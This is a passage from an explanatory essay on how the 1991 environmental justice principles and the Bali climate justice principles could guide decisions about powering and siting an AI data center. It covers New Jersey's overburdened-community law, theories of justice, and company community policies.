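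Wind and solar fit both texts best, though not perfectly. Solar panels in a sunny place average about a quarter of their peak output, so solar alone would require 1,200 megawatts of panels on perhaps 7,000 acres, which raises questions under 1991 Principle 3, on the responsible use of land. Batteries need lithium, some of which comes from places like the Atacama. The company would also need another source, often gas, during long dark, windless spells.

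| Power source | Under the Bali Principles | Under the 1991 Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Gas on site | Fails Principle 2 | Depends on controls and neighbors (Principle 4) |
| New nuclear plant | Fails Principle 10, does well under Principle 2 | Fails Principle 6 |
| Existing large dams | Pass Principle 10, but may raise emissions elsewhere and rarely meet Principle 11 | No direct conflict, unless the dam took treaty land (Principle 11) |
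| New wind and solar with batteries | Meet Principle 2, and Principle 11 if local people control them | Raise questions of land (Principle 3) and toxic manufacturing (Principle 6) |

The texts are fairly clear when wind and solar are available, but much less helpful when they are not. If the site has no room for solar panels and the region has little wind, the planner may have to choose between gas and nuclear power. The Bali coalition rejected both without indicating which is worse. The 1991 delegates did not mention carbon dioxide, so a planner who used only their text would probably prefer well-controlled gas to a reactor, adding a million tons of emissions a year.

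### Principle 6 and the servers

All four options fail 1991 Principle 6 regardless of their power supply, because making chips uses toxic chemicals and generates hazardous waste. Making solar panels and batteries does too, as does treating cancer with radioactive materials. A principle that rules out data centers, solar farms and cancer wards alike cannot help a planner choose between them.

The rest of the principle suggests a more practical reading. The First National People of Color Environmental Leadership Summit also demanded "the containment at the point of production" of toxic substances. Containment would have little purpose if production stopped at once, so the delegates probably expected it to continue for a while. On this reading, Principle 6 sets a direction for companies, which should choose the least toxic process they can, keep the waste inside the plant, and pay for cleaning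 up whatever escapes.

Bali Principle 2 also sets a long-term aim, to "reduce with an aim to eliminate." Bali Principle 10 calls for a moratorium, which is either in force or not. The International Climate Justice Network put long-term aims and outright prohibitions in the same numbered list without marking the difference. A planner therefore has to decide whether to treat each principle as a fixed rule, a consideration to weigh, or a question to answer in public.

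### The principles as fixed rules

A fixed rule is predictable, and a developer cannot get around it by offering a larger community fund. New Jersey has come closest to writing one of the movement's distributive claims into law as a fixed rule. A 2020 statute requires regulators to refuse a permit to certain facilities that cannot avoid adding pollution to an "overburdened" community, unless the project serves a compelling public interest, according to Inside Climate News' *The Fight Over New Jersey’s Tough Environmental Justice Law*. The state defines those communities by fixed shares of low-income, minority or non-English-speaking residents. The rule covers gas power plants, News From The States reports, so it could stop the first of the four options.

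In January 2026 a state appeals court upheld the regulations, agreeing that claims of economic benefit cannot justify new pollution in these communities, according to Earthjustice's *Victory*. A data center developer therefore could not win an exception by pointing to jobs and tax revenue. The New Jersey Business and Industry Association says the rules have had "a chilling effect" on business. In February the scrap recycling industry asked the state's Supreme Court to hear an appeal.

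A fixed rule can miss harm from pollution sources just outside the area it covers. In Vineland, New Jersey, a company called DataOne is building a 300-megawatt data center that will generate its own power. About half the city's residents live in overburdened census tracts, but the project's lots fall just outside them, according to the Pinelands Alliance, a conservation group. Exhaust from the site can still drift into those tracts. WHYY's *Vineland planning board approves 2nd phase of 300-megawatt data center plan* reports that DataOne first applied to run more than 30 gas engines and that the city has since approved a plan with fuel cells and a tank of liquefied natural gas. Fuel cells emit much less nitrogen oxide than engines, so the change helps under 1991 Principle 4, but the cells still turn gas into carbon dioxide.

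Exceptions are the other difficulty. Newark's Ironbound neighborhood already has three power plants. The regional sewage authority wants a fourth, fueled by gas, because its treatment works lost power in Superstorm Sandy in 2012 and released hundreds of millions of gallons of raw sewage. Regulators approved the plant, reasoning that it would run only in emergencies. Residents sued, and two judges stopped construction while the cases continue. Both sides can claim to be protecting the neighborhood's health, and even with the rule in place, people still had to compare the two risks.

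New Jersey's legislators had to add definitions, thresholds and an exception to a single idea before anyone could enforce it. Nobody has done this for the 44 principles in the two texts. If a planner enforced all of them literally, no data center would pass, nor would most of the clean energy the Bali coalition wanted.

### The principles as considerations to weigh

Weighing solves that problem, because a project can do badly on one principle and still be the best choice. It also lets the planner account for the amount of harm, so a few kilograms of well-contained solvent count for less than a refinery's emissions. One of the ten people who tried an early version of the tool built by Pačes-Wiles and colleagues reasoned this way. The participant accepted that a data center might worsen conditions in a burdened community but found it "hard to just say, 'No,'" because they saw development as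 necessary too.

The result then depends on the weights, which neither text supplies. For example, a planner who has ruled out the other two sources might score the harm from gas and nuclear power from 0 to 10 under three headings. The scores below are invented.

| | Climate | Local air | Radioactive hazard | Total with equal weights | Total if radioactive hazard counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
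| Gas | 10 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Nuclear | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 19 |

With equal weights, nuclear power does less harm than gas. If the planner gives radioactive hazard more than about 1.6 times the weight of the other headings, gas does less harm. Two honest planners could therefore agree on every fact, cite the same principles and approve different plants, and a dishonest planner could choose a plant first and then set the weights to favor it.

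The missing weights illustrate Foreman's criticism that the movement did not set priorities. But justifying a particular set of priorities is harder than demanding one. The coalition already set a priority in Bali Principle 10, where it ruled out nuclear power even during a climate crisis because it considered the dangers so serious. A planner who weighs that principle against the others and then approves a reactor overrules the coalition on its most definite point.

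In *Reconceiving Environmental Justice*, the political theorist David Schlosberg (2004) argued that activists demand recognition as well as fair distribution and participation. Recognition means that other people and institutions respect a group and its way of life instead of ignoring or demeaning it. The 1991 delegates asked for it in Principle 12, which honors "the cultural integrity of all our communities," and the Bali coalition asked for it in Principle 16, which concerns preventing the extinction of cultures.

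An account of costs and votes can miss a failure of recognition. Suppose the dams in the example flooded the fishing grounds of an Indigenous people. The power company could pay them the market value of the lost fish and invite them to every hearing, so that distribution and participation both looked adequate. If the company's study still described the river only as a source of megawatt-hours, it would have ignored their way of life. Schlosberg cites a similar complaint from a federation of Amazonian Indigenous organizations, which said that governments and environmental groups left the people living in nature out of their picture of it.

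Some theorists of justice, such as David Miller, object that recognition is not a separate requirement because any fair distribution already assumes equal respect. Schlosberg replies that this may be true in ideal theory, but in practice some communities get more than their share of pollution partly because officials do not respect them. The reply is persuasive for planners, who work with actual officials and neighborhoods.

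Schlosberg also insists that progress on one kind of justice cannot make up for neglect of another. Under this rule, a planner could trade land against water, since both are matters of distribution, but could not offset a secret decision with a larger payment. A project would have to be acceptable under each kind of justice separately before the planner compared totals.

Schlosberg's account still gives no way to decide which of two distributive harms is worse. He thinks priorities rightly change with context, and he borrows the phrase "unity without uniformity" to describe a movement whose members emphasize different injustices. The geographer David Harvey objected that such a movement ends up with many theories of justice, each plausible but incomplete, and needs a single universal one to confront global economic power. Schlosberg has the better case for a protest movement, because fishing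 communities and chip workers can march together without agreeing on a ranking. Harvey's objection is more serious for a permit office, which has to approve or refuse a project. If the office's priorities change with context, whoever describes the context controls the decision.

### The principles as questions

A decision-maker could instead turn the principles into questions and answer them in public before deciding. Paul presents her own principles for technology this way. For the imagined data center, the two texts suggest questions like these:

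- Who needs this computing, and did the neighbors take part in deciding that? (1991 Principle 7)
- What pollution and waste will the project add, and what do people there breathe and drink already? (1991 Principles 4 and 6)
- Which cleaner power sources did the company reject, and why? (Bali Principles 2 and 11)
- Could the people affected have refused, and did they know in time? (Bali Principle 21)
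- Will anyone else have less power, or more expensive power? (Bali Principle 12)
- Who will pay if the harm turns out worse than the forecast? (1991 Principle 9 and Bali Principle 9)

Conflicts between principles are much less of a problem here. A planner who chose the reactor would have to write that the Bali coalition opposed new nuclear plants and explain why a million tons of carbon dioxide a year seemed worse. Opponents could dispute that reason, and voters could remember it. The planner could also use the questions without accepting that either text has any authority, because their value doesn't depend on who first asked them.

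People already ask such questions. When the Raleigh City Council in North Carolina voted 7–1 in October 2026 to pause some data center approvals for six months, residents asked how the city would protect working-class neighborhoods and how they would have a real voice. Natasha DeJarnett, a public health researcher who worked on environmental justice in the Biden White House, said in Heatmap's *What a Biden Environmental Justice Official Wants Data Center Developers to Know* (2026) that nobody had asked one rural Kentucky community for its opinion on a site. She wants officials to choose locations by their effect on health and to check whether many children or elderly people live nearby.

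The disadvantage of questions is that they do not stop anything. A company could write good answers to all six and still build the gas plant. An official could also treat the answers as paperwork, as often happens with environmental reviews. Questions work best alongside a few limits that a legislature has enacted, such as an emission standard that applies everywhere. The legislature would then decide how much pollution is too much, and the questions would cover what a numerical limit cannot capture. A court could enforce this arrangement, because judges can check whether an official answered a question even when they should not decide whether the answer was wise.

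### Who can bind whom

Nobody elected the delegates who adopted the 1991 Principles, and the thirteen organizations behind the Bali Principles represented their own members. A county commission answers to voters, so it can reasonably ask why a document written by other people, some on another continent, should decide what happens to land in the county.

The texts bind the people who adopted them in the sense that others can hold those people to their word. If a signatory of the Bali Principles supported a new reactor for a data center, its allies could fairly accuse it of inconsistency. The texts would bind anyone else only if they agreed to them. For example, a company could write some of the principles into a contract with its neighbors, or a city could adopt them by ordinance.

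Many of the delegates had also lived beside the hazards they described. That gives officials a reason to listen to them, as they would to an experienced engineer, but not a duty to obey. The commission's own authority is also incomplete, because people downwind in the next state, as in Southaven, cannot vote in its elections, and neither can anyone who will live there in fifty years. A movement's declaration may have as good a claim as the commission to be heard on behalf of those people.

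Defenders of the texts can reply that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights also began without legal force. When the United Nations adopted it, Roosevelt (1948), in *On the Adoption of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, told the delegates, "It is not a treaty." Hannum (2014) writes that everyone agrees it imposed no legal obligations on states at the time. Two treaties, the Covenants of 1966, later turned most of it into law, and many lawyers think parts of it now bind every state as customary law.

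The comparison with the Universal Declaration shows that the 1991 and Bali texts may still gain legal force, though they have none in 2026. But the comparison is limited, because governments adopted the Declaration, by 48 votes to none with eight abstentions, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Universal Declaration of Human Rights*. Those governments could then negotiate the treaties themselves, while the movements behind the 1991 and Bali texts have to persuade others to legislate.

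The statements have partly succeeded as a working standard. At least 34 states now include environmental justice in their laws in some form, according to *How States Are Advancing Enviro Justice Policies*, published by the corporate law firm King & Spalding. But legislators have kept the milder parts. California's 1999 law, the first, defines environmental justice as "fair treatment" of people of all races, cultures and incomes under environmental laws, according to a summary by CalRecycle, the state's waste agency. That is close to Principle 2 of the 1991 statement, but well short of its demands for equal partnership and an end to toxic production.

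Making the statements legally binding would not remove their vagueness either. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights is binding and requires a high level of environmental protection in EU policy, but *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that the Charter's articles on health and the environment do not make every increase in energy or water use unlawful. A court would still have to decide which increases are unlawful.

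### A community that disagrees with itself

Both texts give rights to communities, but the members of a community rarely all agree. Suppose the town chosen for the gas plant has 10,000 adults and holds a vote. A thousand of them live downwind and would breathe the exhaust, and 80 percent of those vote against the plant. Of the other 9,000, 60 percent vote in favor because they want the tax revenue. The town approves the plant by 5,600 votes to 4,400, although most of the people downwind voted against it.

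Bali Principle 21 says "local communities" may say "No," and on that wording the town has said yes. Bali Principle 5 gives special weight to "affected communities," which favors the thousand. The 1991 delegates did not specify in Principle 7 who the equal partners are. A decision-maker could publish the vote by neighborhood as well as in total, and give a separate answer to the people with the most exposure. This would prevent the majority's consent from being treated as everyone's, though it would not settle who should win.

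Hearings raise the same problem, since the people who attend are seldom typical. The tool built by Pačes-Wiles and colleagues has nine public comments for Orange County, North Carolina, where about 150,000 people live. Some volunteers who tested the tool asked whom its testimony represented, and planners should ask the same about any public meeting.

### Laws and company policies so far

No US statute on data centers appears to adopt either set of principles. Washington State's draft principles, which borrow from Principle 7 of the 1991 set, apply to government generally. *Energy in Environmental Justice Across the States* (2025), a survey of state laws, cites the 1991 summit as background.

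A New Jersey bill from June 2026 comes close to using the principles as questions, though it does not mention them. The New Jersey Legislature's *Responsible Data Center Development and Resource Protection Act* (2026) would require the developer of a data center of 25 megawatts or more to file an impact statement before applying to build. The statement would cover 19 subjects, including water use, noise, greenhouse gases and cumulative effects. Projects in overburdened communities would get "heightened scrutiny." Contracts for nuclear power would count toward the required alternative energy, so the bill plainly does not follow Bali Principle 10. It also reverses prior informed consent, because the developer would receive approval automatically if the State Planning Commission failed to respond within 60 days.

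Companies have drawn on environmental justice mainly when buying renewable power. According to Trellis, Microsoft agreed in 2020 to buy power for its data centers from 500 megawatts of solar projects, in a deal that set aside $50 million for community-led grants and investments. *How Microsoft Plans to Bring Environmental Justice into Renewable Energy Procurement* (2023), from the engineering firm WSP, describes a framework that WSP and Microsoft wrote together for directing the benefits of such projects to vulnerable communities.

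Microsoft's newer policy on data centers does not use the term. In *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026), the company promises to pay for its own electricity, replenish more water than it uses, create local jobs, pay full property taxes, and fund training and nonprofits. A Canadian version, *Building AI infrastructure the Community-First way in Canada* (2026), adds that communities should share the benefits of AI infrastructure and "should not bear the costs." This is close to Bali Principle 15, on not pushing costs onto communities.

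Microsoft's main promises all concern distribution. If it kept them, a host town would be better protected than most. On participation, the company promises to listen, publish water data for each region and appoint local liaisons. It accepts that elected local officials should make the important decisions, but it does not promise to withdraw if the neighbors object.
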